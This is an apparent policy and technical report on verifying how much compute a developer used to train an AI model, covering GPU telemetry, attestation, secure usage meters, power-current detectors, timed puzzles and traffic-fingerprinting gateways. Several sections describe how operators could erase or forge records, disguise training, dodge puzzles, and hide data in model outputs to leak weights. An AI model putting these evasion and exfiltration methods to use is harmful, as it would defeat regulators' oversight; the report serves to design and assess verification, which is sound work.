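| Accounting log | An administrator, or anyone who restarts the driver; new programs also displace old entries | Entries for running programs, if the administrator clears only finished ones; otherwise only saved copies |
| Clock and power limits | An administrator; a reboot restores the defaults | The current setting, but no history |
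| Volatile error counts | An administrator, or anyone who restarts the driver | Lifetime error counts |
| Lifetime error counts before Ampere | An administrator | Records of retired pages |
| Lifetime error counts on Ampere and later | No documented function | The counts themselves |
| Retired pages and remapped rows | No documented function | The records, apart from remappings that the GPU has replaced |
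| Total time with the driver loaded | No documented function | The total |
| ECC mode | An administrator, with a reboot | The current setting and the earlier error counts |
| Saved logs and monitoring data | Whoever runs the server that stores them | Copies that other people hold |

Where the table lists no documented function, NVIDIA's public tools don't offer one, but changing the record may still be possible. The manufacturer presumably has some method of writing to the InfoROM, and a government might be able to obtain or copy that method.

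### Falsifying a record

An operator can also replace a true reading with a false one. Monfared and colleagues write that a host with privileged access can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log, which would reveal later changes. They make these claims to explain why they developed their own method, and don't demonstrate them experimentally.

An operator who controls the GPU driver can change the readings that a verifier sees on the operator's computer, because NVML and nvidia-smi get their data from the driver. NVIDIA publishes the source code of the part of its driver that runs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Armstrong (2024) explains in *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* that Blackwell GPUs only work with this open version, so an operator who wants to change the driver can start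 from readable code. A verifier can also use the published code to check how the driver handles each reading, but this only helps if the verifier can confirm that the operator is running the same code.

The claim is less certain for data stored on the card. Suppose a card's InfoROM holds a count of 40 lifetime errors and an altered driver reports 12. The stored count is still 40, and an inspector could read it by moving the card to a trusted computer. To defeat that check, the operator would have to rewrite the InfoROM or prevent the errors from being recorded there.

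For some records, a verifier can also get a second reading without moving the card. NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics* describes a management connection that reports the number of remapped rows without using the driver. If its count differs from the one in nvidia-smi, one of them is wrong. Matching counts are only moderately reassuring, because the connection usually leads to a small management computer in the server that the operator also controls.

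### Innocent reasons for missing records

Records can disappear without anyone trying to hide anything. Apart from routine maintenance, hardware faults can force a restart that erases the accounting log. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of A100 and H100 failures, describes faults that require staff to reset the GPU or reboot the machine. In one, the GPU "falls off the bus", meaning the host can no longer reach it.

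After a serious memory error, the driver records the faulty row in the InfoROM, but the remapping takes effect only after the GPU is reset, which also erases the accounting log. A missing log therefore has a plausible innocent explanation if the card has also gained a remapped row. About 96 of the 162 uncorrected errors expected in the example run should leave such a row, because remapping succeeded after 59% of these errors on Delta's H100s.

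Replacing a card removes its records from the cluster, and the operator may have no chance to save them first. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU training cluster, describes a card that staff replaced because the host no longer recognised it. The card had shown no remapping for uncorrectable errors and none of the driver's numbered error messages during the study period. An honest operator could keep such cards for inspection. If it returned them under warranty, the manufacturer could at least confirm receiving them.

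Permanent records can fail too. Huawei Cloud's *How Do I Handle the infoROM Error?* explains that if a GPU's InfoROM fails a health check, the driver doesn't rely on its contents, which may affect the stored error records. An earlier edition of the page-retirement guide, NVIDIA's *Dynamic Page Retirement* (2013), describes a timing fault that could prevent an error from being saved when a job ended. When the driver fails to save a remapping, it writes a numbered message to the system log. That message supports an innocent explanation for a missing record, but the system log is a file on the host, so the operator could have forged it.

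A verifier can estimate how many gaps to expect in the logs. If each of the example run's nearly 300 breakdowns hit one of the 1,250 machines at random and forced a restart, about 990 machines (79%) would have no breakdowns. If the operator also saved its logs before planned restarts and the buffers didn't overflow, those machines would have complete records, which would be more than enough to distinguish a 60-day run from a 38-day one.

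If logs were missing on most machines, the operator would need another explanation. They could blame a driver update, because operators may update a whole cluster at once. The verifier could check whether the driver version had changed, but the operator could schedule a real update for the day after the run ended. Requiring operators to save their logs before planned maintenance would remove this excuse and leave only the gaps due to crashes.

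Without such a rule, a cheating developer is probably safer erasing records than falsifying them, because a gap can look like an accident, while a false reading that contradicts another record is evidence of intent. This matters especially for Shavit's "covert adversary", who must still appear compliant.

### What a false record has to match

How much an operator would have to falsify depends on what the developer misreports. Suppose the example run took 60 days at 40% of peak, and the developer declares 38 days at 30%. The developer then has to account for 22 days of GPU activity. A reboot could erase the accounting log, but the machines would also have to appear idle on those days in the saved readings of power, temperature and utilisation, in the scheduler's job records, and in any electricity data the verifier could get.

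Declaring 60 days at 19% would require fewer changes. The accounting log, utilisation readings, error counts and total driver time could stay as they are, because none depends on how much arithmetic the chips did while busy. The developer would have to falsify only the readings that do, such as tensor activity and power. If nobody had required it to record tensor activity, it would have one fewer record to falsify. A regulator that wants to catch this lie would have to require the relevant readings before the run begins.

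The main difficulty in falsifying readings on a large scale is keeping them consistent. If the operator saved the nine signals in Rahman and Tajdari's study once a second, the example run would produce about 470 billion readings. A program could change them all, but the altered readings would have to make physical sense. For instance, a card that draws less power should usually be cooler, and a breakdown should interrupt work on all the GPUs that were training together. Rahman and Tajdari argue that monitoring the chips, the cluster and the whole facility makes evasion harder, because the operator has to falsify the readings at every level at once. This advantage is smaller if the operator also controls the cluster's and the facility's records.

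A developer might not know until late in a run that it will exceed the threshold. If the verifier has been collecting copies of the readings every week, the developer can't change the early ones. It would have to start falsifying readings before it knew whether it needed to, or explain a sudden change mid-run.

One administrator with the right tools could install an altered driver on all 1,250 machines, so falsifying telemetry across a large cluster doesn't necessarily require many people. But the engineers who run the cluster need true readings to find overheating cards and slow machines. The operator would have to give the engineers and the verifier different records, and anyone who saw both could report the difference. The risk of exposure is probably greater at a company whose employees can safely speak to a regulator than in a secret government programme, where few people may have access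 and talking may be a crime.

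## Can the chip itself vouch for its records?

NVIDIA's chips don't sign their ordinary telemetry before the driver receives it, so a verifier has to start with the logs that the operator's own software writes and make them as hard to change as possible.

### Making a log hard to edit later

The operator's simplest precaution is to send each entry to an outside party soon after writing it. A reboot then can't destroy the only copy, and a later edit would make the operator's version differ from the outside party's copy.

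A developer that doesn't want to hand over detailed readings from its cluster can send hashes of them instead. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string, often 32 bytes long. Changing a single digit of the data produces a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find other data that gives the same string.

Logging software can also chain the entries by including the hash of each entry in the next one. Suppose a log has 500 entries and the operator changes entry 200 from 98% busy to idle. The hash of entry 200 no longer matches the one stored in entry 201. Correcting entry 201 changes its hash too, so the operator has to correct every later entry as well. Software could do this in a moment, but a verifier who already held the old final hash would see that the new one was different.

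The verifier, or an independent timestamping service, should record when each hash arrives. Otherwise the operator, which controls the clocks on its own machines, could write two months of backdated entries in an afternoon. For the example run, one hash an hour from each of the 1,250 machines would total 1.8 million hashes, or about 58 megabytes. The verifier could later ask for the full logs of a few randomly chosen machines and check that they produce the same hashes. A missing hash would reveal a gap within an hour, while the operator's staff should still remember the cause.

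None of this helps if an entry was false from the start. If an altered driver halves every reading of tensor activity, the software will hash, chain and timestamp the halved numbers, and every later check will pass.

### How a chip proves what it is running

To rule out an altered driver or firmware, a verifier needs proof of which software produced the readings. Such proof relies on digital signatures. The signer uses a private key to sign data, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

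Secure boot normally prevents an operator from replacing a GPU's firmware, because the chip checks the manufacturer's signature each time it starts. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also describes rollback protection, in which the chip stores a version number and rejects older firmware. Without it, an operator could reinstall an old, correctly signed version with a known flaw. Shavit notes that NVIDIA has already used signed firmware to enforce limits on cryptocurrency mining.

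Secure boot protects the chip from unsigned firmware but tells a distant verifier nothing. Attestation fills that gap. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, set out the main steps, and a typical exchange goes like this:

1. The chip generates its own pair of keys and keeps the private key inside. Generating the pair elsewhere and copying it in is less secure, because somebody might keep a copy.
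2. The manufacturer or a regulator registers the public key as belonging to that chip.
3. The verifier sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip calculates hashes of the firmware it has loaded and collects its configuration settings.
5. The chip signs these measurements together with the random number and returns them.
6. The verifier checks the signature against the registered key and compares the hashes with those of approved firmware.

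The random number stops the operator from replaying an answer that the chip gave last month, before somebody changed its firmware.

A valid signature proves which key signed a message and that nobody has changed the message since, but not that the message is true. O'Gara and colleagues warn that when a secure module receives corrupted input, nobody can trust its output, even if the module processed the input correctly. If the operator's driver passed the chip a false figure of 19% and the chip signed it, the verifier would still find the signature valid.

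### What NVIDIA's confidential computing covers

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have offered attestation since the H100 as part of confidential computing, a feature that lets a cloud customer use a GPU without letting the cloud provider read the customer's data. The customer's program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the host's processor, and exchanges encrypted data with the GPU. Before sending anything valuable, the customer can request an attestation report from the GPU.

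The attestation report covers the GPU's identity, firmware and configuration, but not its use. According to Monfared and colleagues, confidential computing keeps the work private and gives telemetry some basic protection, but it doesn't guarantee an account of the resources used. In the example, all 10,000 GPUs could return valid reports, and these would look the same whether the run lasted 38 days or 60.

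Attestation could still make the ordinary readings more trustworthy. A TEE can attest to its own software, so a verifier could require the operator to run an approved driver and monitoring program inside it, and an altered driver would have the wrong hash. Petrie and Aarne mention two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, that are using TEEs to build credible records of how a model was trained. Among the options that need no new hardware, this is probably the closest to a usage log that a regulator could rely on. But it may be hard to apply to a large run. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs, although NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would.

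The larger difficulty is that confidential computing protects a customer from the owner of the machine, and the customer has no reason to attack its own job. A verifier needs protection from an operator who may have sole access to the chips for months and may have the customer's help. Monfared and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's threat model explicitly excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use, and advanced physical attacks. Researchers have published practical, low-cost breaks of NVIDIA's confidential computing and repeated attacks on the TEEs of host processors.

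An attacker who extracts a chip's private key can use an ordinary computer to sign any reading in that chip's name. Attackers can also target secure boot. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack that briefly disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks the firmware's signature. On a chip without protection against this, altered firmware can pass the check and run.

Every check also depends on NVIDIA, which certifies the chips' keys and signs their closed-source firmware. A national regulator might accept this, much as it accepts other manufacturers' certificates, but it is a serious weakness between rival states. Shavit considers the possibility that a chipmaker and a developer could collude on firmware with a hidden way to switch logging off. A Chinese inspector of an American laboratory would have to trust an American company's keys, and an American inspector would face the same problem at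 a laboratory that uses Huawei chips.

### Three requirements for trustworthy readings

Rahman and Tajdari, whose training detector works only on genuine readings, list three things that a monitoring system would need:

- **A protected read path.** The monitoring program has to get the counters from a source that the operator can't alter, such as a protected area at the edge of the GPU's firmware.
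- **Signed transmission.** A key held in hardware has to sign the readings on their way to the verifier. The signature should also cover a fresh random number, so that the operator can't send last week's inference readings while the GPU is training.
- **Verified monitoring software.** Attestation has to cover the monitoring program and the detector itself. Otherwise the operator could install a detector that labels everything as inference.

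Engineers already know how to sign data and attest to software. The read path is harder to build because it probably requires new firmware, which only the manufacturer can sign. Even a perfect read path for the detector's nine signals would leave out tensor activity.

### A meter that the owner can't reset

O'Gara and colleagues propose secure meters for GPUs. These would count the same kinds of events as a GPU's performance counters, but users couldn't reset them. The chip would sign their readings, so a regulator could check whether a training run had crossed a threshold.

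A meter's usefulness depends heavily on what it counts. It could count clock cycles, which are easy to count and relatively hard to tamper with. But a chip still uses cycles while it waits, so a cycle meter would expose a developer who declared 38 days instead of 60 but not one who declared 19% of peak instead of 40%. A meter of tensor-core operations could catch both. Over the 60 days, it would rise by about 2.1×10^21 operations on each GPU at 40% of peak, and by about 9.8×10^20 at 19%. However, it would also count recomputation and work other than training.

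The meter also has to keep its total when the power goes off. Flash memory can do this but is slow to write and wears out, so the chip can't update it after every operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total perhaps once an hour. With hourly saves alone, an operator could cut the power just before a save and erase nearly an hour of work from the total, so they also suggest adding a capacitor, which stores enough electricity for one last save when the power fails.

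Counter size is a smaller problem. A 64-bit counter that recorded every operation would overflow in about 13 hours at 40% of peak, so it would have to count in larger units, such as billions of operations.

### Receipts that follow the model

A total for each chip doesn't show which model the work went into. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), that would show this. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned their study.

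In one design, each AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a second, open-source chip called a guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor. If anyone opens the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the private key, so the device can no longer sign anything.

The guarantee processor issues signed "receipts" recording what data the chip processed and how. When a GPU sends an intermediate result to another GPU, the receipt goes with it and includes the amount of computation the result took. The processors can then add up the receipts from the finished model back to its random starting parameters. In the example, the total would be 2.1×10^25 FLOP. The developer could give the regulator this total, or only a signed statement that it exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and keep the model's design secret.

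The processors must avoid counting the same work twice when many GPUs use one result. They must also recognise when the results of other computation are loaded as ordinary data. For example, a developer could do part of the calculation on unmonitored chips and load the results as if they were training texts. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues consider this problem open but probably solvable.

In the earliest, more ambitious vision for flexHEG, the devices would have enforced agreed rules by themselves and sent nothing to any authority. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues now consider key parts of that vision infeasible, at least for the first versions, because they would require almost flawless software and enclosures. They expect early devices to need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a register of who owns them and where they are.

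### Snapshots of the model in memory

In Shavit's proposal, the chip's firmware occasionally takes a snapshot of the part of the model that the chip holds in memory, rather than counting operations. It does this at random times, because otherwise the developer could swap in a harmless model just before each snapshot. The firmware saves the snapshot on the developer's own storage and either keeps only its hash on the chip or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.

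For each hash, the developer has to produce the matching snapshot and a transcript of the training run behind it, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. The verifier then tests whether this training would have produced that snapshot. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original and might not give exactly the same result, so the verifier needs tests that use less compute but still detect a false transcript. If the transcript is genuine, the verifier can calculate the training compute from the model's size and data.

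Inspectors would then visit randomly chosen chips, check their serial numbers and stored hashes, and look for signs of tampering. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its signed firmware, but argues that most such attacks leave damage that an inspector would find.

The sample can be small. The example run passes 10^25 FLOP after 29 days, so any snapshot from the remaining 31 days would be incriminating. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95.5% of the chips in the run will hold at least one from that period. Suppose the operator owns 100,000 chips and used 10,000 of them. A randomly chosen chip then has a 9.55% chance of holding the evidence, and the chance of finding it among *n* chips is:

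chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 0.0955)^n

Inspecting 23 chips gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that was used in the run. A developer could make those chips harder to find by using fewer of them and spreading the run over a year. For a run of about 10^25 FLOP on a small, unknown subset of 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that the same 90% chance would require 771 inspections a year. To cover ten million faster chips worldwide, he estimates about 232,000 inspections a year and 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

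The firmware has to find the model in memory, but different training programs put it in different places. The firmware also cannot easily distinguish training from unrelated work such as climate modelling. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips at first, so an undeclared run could take place on those.

### What exists in late 2026

No protected usage meter seems to be in commercial use. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power from outside, which is useful but doesn't count operations. NVIDIA's own fleet-monitoring software, which gathers readings from a customer's GPUs, is opt-in, so an operator who wanted to hide activity could leave it off the relevant machines. A missing report would be suspicious only if a regulator had made the software compulsory.

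In the United States, the bill that comes closest is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smuggling and does not deal with how owners use their chips. The version that a House committee passed in March would require exported chips to have a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The bill would not affect a developer that trains in the United States on chips that never left the country.

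The mechanism doesn't have to be electronic. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a congressional statement calling location verification a requirement, but the text Rehman quotes would allow periodic on-site audits instead. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports a committee vote of 42 to 0 and likewise says the bill doesn't force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off.

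Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Congress still had to pass the package.

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether electronic tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA staff had told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and the company didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

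The answer matters for usage meters because they share technology with location checks. In the location scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a private key, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server. A chip that can do this already has the key and firmware it would need to sign a usage total. If the government accepts audits instead, the Act's location requirement will not advance usage meters. The bill also orders a study of further safeguards, which might include usage meters.

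### Privacy, security, cost and chips already sold

Companies and governments have reason to worry about a device that reports on their computers. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which gave American agencies a backdoor into voice messages and was never widely adopted, partly because of privacy concerns. They suggest monitoring only high-end AI chips, publishing the mechanism's design, and sharing data only with the owner's knowledge. A signed total would also reveal much less than the logs a regulator might otherwise request. This would reassure companies more than armed forces, which may consider even the size of a training run secret.

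A monitoring device could also give attackers a new way to steal data or disable chips. This risk grows with how much of the chip's memory the device can read, so a simple meter is safer than a guarantee processor that sees everything. In secure data centres that have no outside connection, Shavit's hashes could stay on the chip until an inspector arrives. A meter only has to report, so its designers can leave out any remote off switch. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues keep the tamper circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the circuit remotely.

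O'Gara and colleagues think the extra parts might not raise the price of an already expensive chip by a large percentage, but nobody will know until someone builds them. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally consider a 1% to 2% increase a significant burden, but that the threshold might rise to 5% if regulations required the device. Sealed enclosures also make repairs harder and can raise false alarms. If each enclosure raised one false alarm every 100 years, a cluster of 10,000 would have about 16 during the 60-day run. That is tolerable compared with nearly 300 ordinary breakdowns, unless each alarm destroys the GPU. Petrie and Aarne think visible evidence of tampering is enough for verification, so the enclosure needn't disable anything.

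The chips already in use are the hardest problem. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers began at the end of 2026, unmonitored chips would stop being useful for frontier training between about September 2030 and late 2034.

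New firmware would be faster, but it would work only on chips that already have the necessary security features. Shavit warns that an operator might keep the old firmware until just before an inspection, so the chips would have to attest to the update when it was due. A separate guarantee processor could also go into existing servers, for instance in place of the network card. Petrie and Aarne caution that an attacker could probably disconnect such an add-on from the GPU more easily than a built-in one.

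## Can a verifier measure use without trusting the operator's software?

Until chips sign their own usage records, a verifier can look for evidence that doesn't depend on the driver. It could measure the electrical current a GPU draws, time how fast the GPU solves a puzzle, or record the data that enters and leaves the cluster. Electrical current measurements have the best experimental results so far, but those results come from one type of GPU and very small jobs.

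### Reading the current in the power cable

A Rogowski coil is a flexible loop that clips around a power cable. A change in the cable's current changes the magnetic field around it, which produces a small voltage in the coil. A steady current produces no voltage, so the coil records the pattern of changes in the GPU's activity but not its total energy use.

Gargiulo and Kulp clipped a coil to the power cable of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces at about ten million samples per second. They ran inference and three kinds of training on each of 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. The other traces came from 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU. A pair of random forests, arranged like Rahman and Tajdari's, sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Always guessing "training" would have been 55% accurate. The test always used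 models absent from the forests' training data, which matters because a verifier may not know what model an operator is running.

Nearly all the useful signal was below 20 kHz. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, accuracy was still about 95%, so a verifier could probably use much slower and cheaper recording equipment.

The classifier was then tested on each of the four disguises that had slowed training, after seeing examples of only the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, which hid light fine-tuning in a long stretch of inference, it caught only 48% to 88%, depending on the model. The optimiser update took up about 1% of each recording, too little to shift averages over five seconds.

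Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the dip during the update itself:

depth of dip = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median level)

The rule changes the label from inference to training if the dip is deeper than about 32% and consists mostly of low frequencies. The dips in the disguised traces were typically about 68% deep, and the rule raised detection to at least 98%. An operator who knew about the rule might find a way to make the dip shallower, but this was not tested.

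The classifier may also work less well on other people's recordings. All the inference in Gargiulo and Kulp's data consisted of reading prompts, not generating answers. Kimpson later tried their two published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. One labelled every recording of prompt reading as training. The other made this mistake only 2.4% of the time, but completely missed a run in which training and inference shared the GPU at full speed.

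### Comparing the current with the declaration

Kimpson's own detector learns what the declared work looks like and flags everything else. It needs no examples of cheating, because it only checks whether the current matches the declaration. It is also harder to evade than an ordinary classifier, because the operator must make training look like the specific work it declared rather than just unlike training.

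The detector is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits a set of recordings at random points. An unusual recording takes fewer splits to isolate than a typical one, which has many similar neighbours. Kimpson built the forest from recordings of a language model reading prompts and generating answers, and of an idle GPU. Kimpson then set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of a separate set of declared recordings exceeded.

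The data covered 23.4 hours on one H200. Kimpson hid training in five ways, including alternating it with inference, running both at once and capping the GPU's power. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. Most of these recordings date from the detector's development, so the day Kimpson set aside for continuous monitoring is a stronger test. On that day, the detector raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. The episodes lasted between five seconds and four minutes, and all of them alternated with inference, so the continuous test did not cover training and inference running at once.

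The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. It raised none during those 28 minutes of inference, though such a short test can't rule out a rate of about 6.3 an hour. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce around 63,000 false alarms an hour for inspectors to handle.

The reference recordings have to include every kind of declared work. When Kimpson left out prompt reading, the detector flagged all of it. The recordings also have to cover several days, because with a short reference from a single session, the detector flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. If the operator secretly trains while the verifier is making the recordings, the detector can miss hidden training without raising any false alarms.

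A company that serves many models would need a much larger reference than Kimpson's, which covered one model with 168 million parameters. The example model is about 1,200 times larger and would run on thousands of GPUs. Those GPUs would pause to communicate, and neither study recorded such pauses.

An alarm also doesn't identify the undeclared work. Non-AI programs kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time, so inspectors would still have to find out what had run. In the example, the detector could expose training that the operator declared as answering users' questions, or training on day 39 on machines that were supposedly idle. It would be less useful against a developer who declared 19% of peak instead of 40%, because the declared work would itself be training. Kimpson and colleagues found that power draw alone only weakly bounds the amount of hidden computation.

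### Timing the answer to a puzzle

A verifier can also test a GPU without using a sensor. It sends the GPU a puzzle and measures how long the correct answer takes. An idle GPU answers within a predictable time. If another program is using the same parts of the chip, the answer takes longer. Each puzzle contains a new random number, so the operator can't work out the answer in advance.

Monfared and colleagues tested four such probes, which stress different parts of the GPU. In the first, the GPU has to find an input whose hash falls below a certain number, and the only known way is to keep guessing. If one input in 8,192 qualifies, the GPU needs 8,192 guesses on average. The standard deviation of the solving time is about as large as the average, so a single time is a poor estimate of the average. Averaging 100 times reduces the standard error to about 10% of the average. Each guess needs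 about a megabyte of memory, which makes it harder for the operator to pass the puzzle to a cheaper chip.

The second probe is a sequential delay function. The GPU squares a large number, keeps the remainder after dividing by another large number, and repeats this on the result about a million times. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra cores can't speed up the chain. The GPU runs up to 256 chains side by side to keep more of the chip busy. Solving times vary much less than for the hash puzzles, so the verifier needs fewer answers.

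For the third probe, the GPU multiplies random matrices with 32,768 rows and columns on the tensor cores that training relies on. One multiplication takes about 7×10^13 operations, or at least 0.07 seconds on an H100. The verifier can check the result without repeating all this work. If the GPU claims that C is the product of A and B, the verifier picks a random column of numbers, *r*, and checks that:

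A × (B × r) = C × r

This check takes about 11,000 times fewer operations than the full multiplication. Monfared and colleagues repeat it five times, which leaves at most a 1 in 32 chance of accepting a wrong product. As with the hash puzzles, solving times depend partly on luck, because the GPU must try new matrices until a result meets a target.

The last probe tests whether data the verifier put in the GPU's memory has stayed there. The verifier first fills most of the memory with random data, 60 gigabytes in the experiment. At an unpredictable moment, it asks for a hash that the GPU can calculate only by reading this data in random order. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower link. On an H100, this added more than 350 milliseconds, a delay that was easy to detect.

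Monfared and colleagues also ran language models alongside the probes. On a T4, a small data-centre card from 2018, hash puzzles took somewhat longer when a model occupied 2 gigabytes of memory and longer still when one occupied 9. On an H100, larger models delayed the matrix puzzles more. A model with 72 billion parameters pushed some of the 60 gigabytes out of memory, which the memory test detected. The models were doing inference, so the results don't show how much training would delay an answer.

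The first three probes run continuously, noticeably increase the GPU's power use, and take computing time from honest work. The memory test uses almost no extra power because it runs only about once a minute, but it occupies 60 gigabytes of memory all the time. An H100 usually has 80, so few operators could accept this on a GPU doing useful work.

Monfared and colleagues describe the measurements as statistical indicators, not cryptographic proof of what a GPU did. They set no formal thresholds and did not measure how often the probes would raise false alarms or miss hidden work.

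A slow answer is most informative when the GPU is supposed to be idle. Suppose the developer in the example declares 38 days of training and says the machines were idle for the other 22. The verifier could send puzzles during those 22 days, and GPUs that were still training would tend to answer late. During declared work, a GPU would be slow even if the developer were honest, so the verifier would have to know how much delay that work normally causes.

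An operator could pause its hidden training whenever a puzzle arrived. If puzzles took up 5% of the time, the pauses would slow the training by only about 5%. The memory test is harder to beat this way, because the operator would first have to copy the 60 gigabytes back to the GPU, which would take about a second on an H100.

The operator could also pass the puzzle to another GPU. Monfared and colleagues suggest using tiny rounding differences to identify the model of GPU that produced an answer, but these can't distinguish two GPUs of the same model. A verifier could challenge every declared GPU at once, so that the operator would need a spare GPU for each busy one. The test would still run on hardware that the operator controls, as Kimpson and colleagues point out.

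### Recording what enters and leaves the cluster

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording all the data that crosses a cluster's boundary. The design, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, focuses on clusters that answer requests from outside customers.

All traffic between the cluster and the outside world would pass through a gateway, which hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the original data, and the verifier never sees it. Later, the verifier picks some hashes and asks the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility. The facility runs the declared model on the same questions and checks whether its answers produce the same hashes.

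The operator and the verifier don't have to trust the same processor. A passive optical splitter diverts part of the light in a fibre into a second fibre and has no electronics that somebody could reprogram. The operator can use one splitter to confirm that only hashes are going to the verifier, and the verifier can use another to confirm that the operator's equipment hasn't changed them.

The gateway also has to block hidden messages. Network connections carry port numbers that the sender can often choose freely. An operator could smuggle out about 10 megabytes a day by choosing between ports 5000 and 5001 a thousand times a second. The gateway therefore replaces such numbers with random ones. To generate them, each side commits to a secret number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result. The gateway also sends data on a fixed schedule,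 which makes it hard to hide a message in the timing.

This method can detect the results of undeclared work when they leave the cluster, but it doesn't directly detect the work. If the example cluster trained a model for 60 days while supposedly answering users' questions, the gateway would not record the training, but the verifier might notice that the cluster sent out very few answers. The operator also couldn't send out the finished model as an ordinary file without a matching declaration. If the operator used the new model to answer customers, the facility would get different answers when it ran the declared model.

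The answers could still carry hidden information. Because of small rounding differences, the facility can't always reproduce them exactly, so it has to accept some variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could then leak 40 million bits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. At the same rate per GPU, the example cluster could leak 2 million bits per second and would need about 18.5 days to send out a model with 200 billion 16-bit parameters, which takes up 400 gigabytes. Requiring software that always gives exactly the same answer to the same input could prevent most of this leakage, and such software already exists for some large models.

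The gateway does not address hidden messages in users' prompts. All outgoing data must also pass through it, and a radio link or a storage drive carried out of the building would bypass it. Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, but they estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs could require up to 320 billion. Commercial network equipment already does similar work at more than 100 billion bits per second, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

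Recording the traffic between GPUs could directly reveal the regular bursts of communication that training produces. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that capturing all of this traffic would mean redesigning proprietary hardware, some of which is in the same package as the AI chip. Recorders further from the chips would be easier to install but would miss part of the traffic. If the traffic were encrypted, the verifier could learn little from it without the keys.

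### Installation and cost

None of these studies gives a full price per GPU, but some of the storage costs are easy to estimate. Cankaya and colleagues assume €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive. Kimpson's equipment took about 200,000 samples per second, at two bytes each. Over 60 days, that would come to 2.1 terabytes per GPU, or about €37 of storage. The verifier could reduce this by analysing the readings immediately and discarding most of them. The sensors, installation and inspectors would probably cost much more.

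Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the gateway would require an operator with 100,000 GPUs to store up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, or €225 per GPU. The estimate is deliberately high because it assumes no compression and a separate data packet for every token.

| | Current sensor | Timed puzzles | Traffic fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Changes in the current a GPU draws | Delays caused by other work on the GPU, or by data missing from its memory | Data entering and leaving the cluster |
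| Who installs it | The verifier, at each monitored GPU | The operator runs the verifier's program | Both sides, at every outside connection |
| Known cost per GPU | About €37 for 60 days of raw readings; sensor and staff costs unknown | No new equipment; extra power and computing time, or 60 GB of memory | Up to €225 for a year of stored traffic; gateway cost unknown |
| What the operator can still do | Disguise the work, corrupt the reference recordings or tamper with the sensor | Pause hidden work or pass puzzles to another GPU of the same model | Hide data in answers or use another way out |

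Kimpson assumes that the operator can't touch the sensor, but it would be in the operator's building for months. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the regulator would probably need continuous on-site monitoring. The coil also misses the current that a GPU draws through its slot on the circuit board instead of the power cable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that one sensor per server rack might be enough if the verifier can accept larger errors. That would require far fewer devices, but neither study of electrical current tested a sensor that covered several GPUs.

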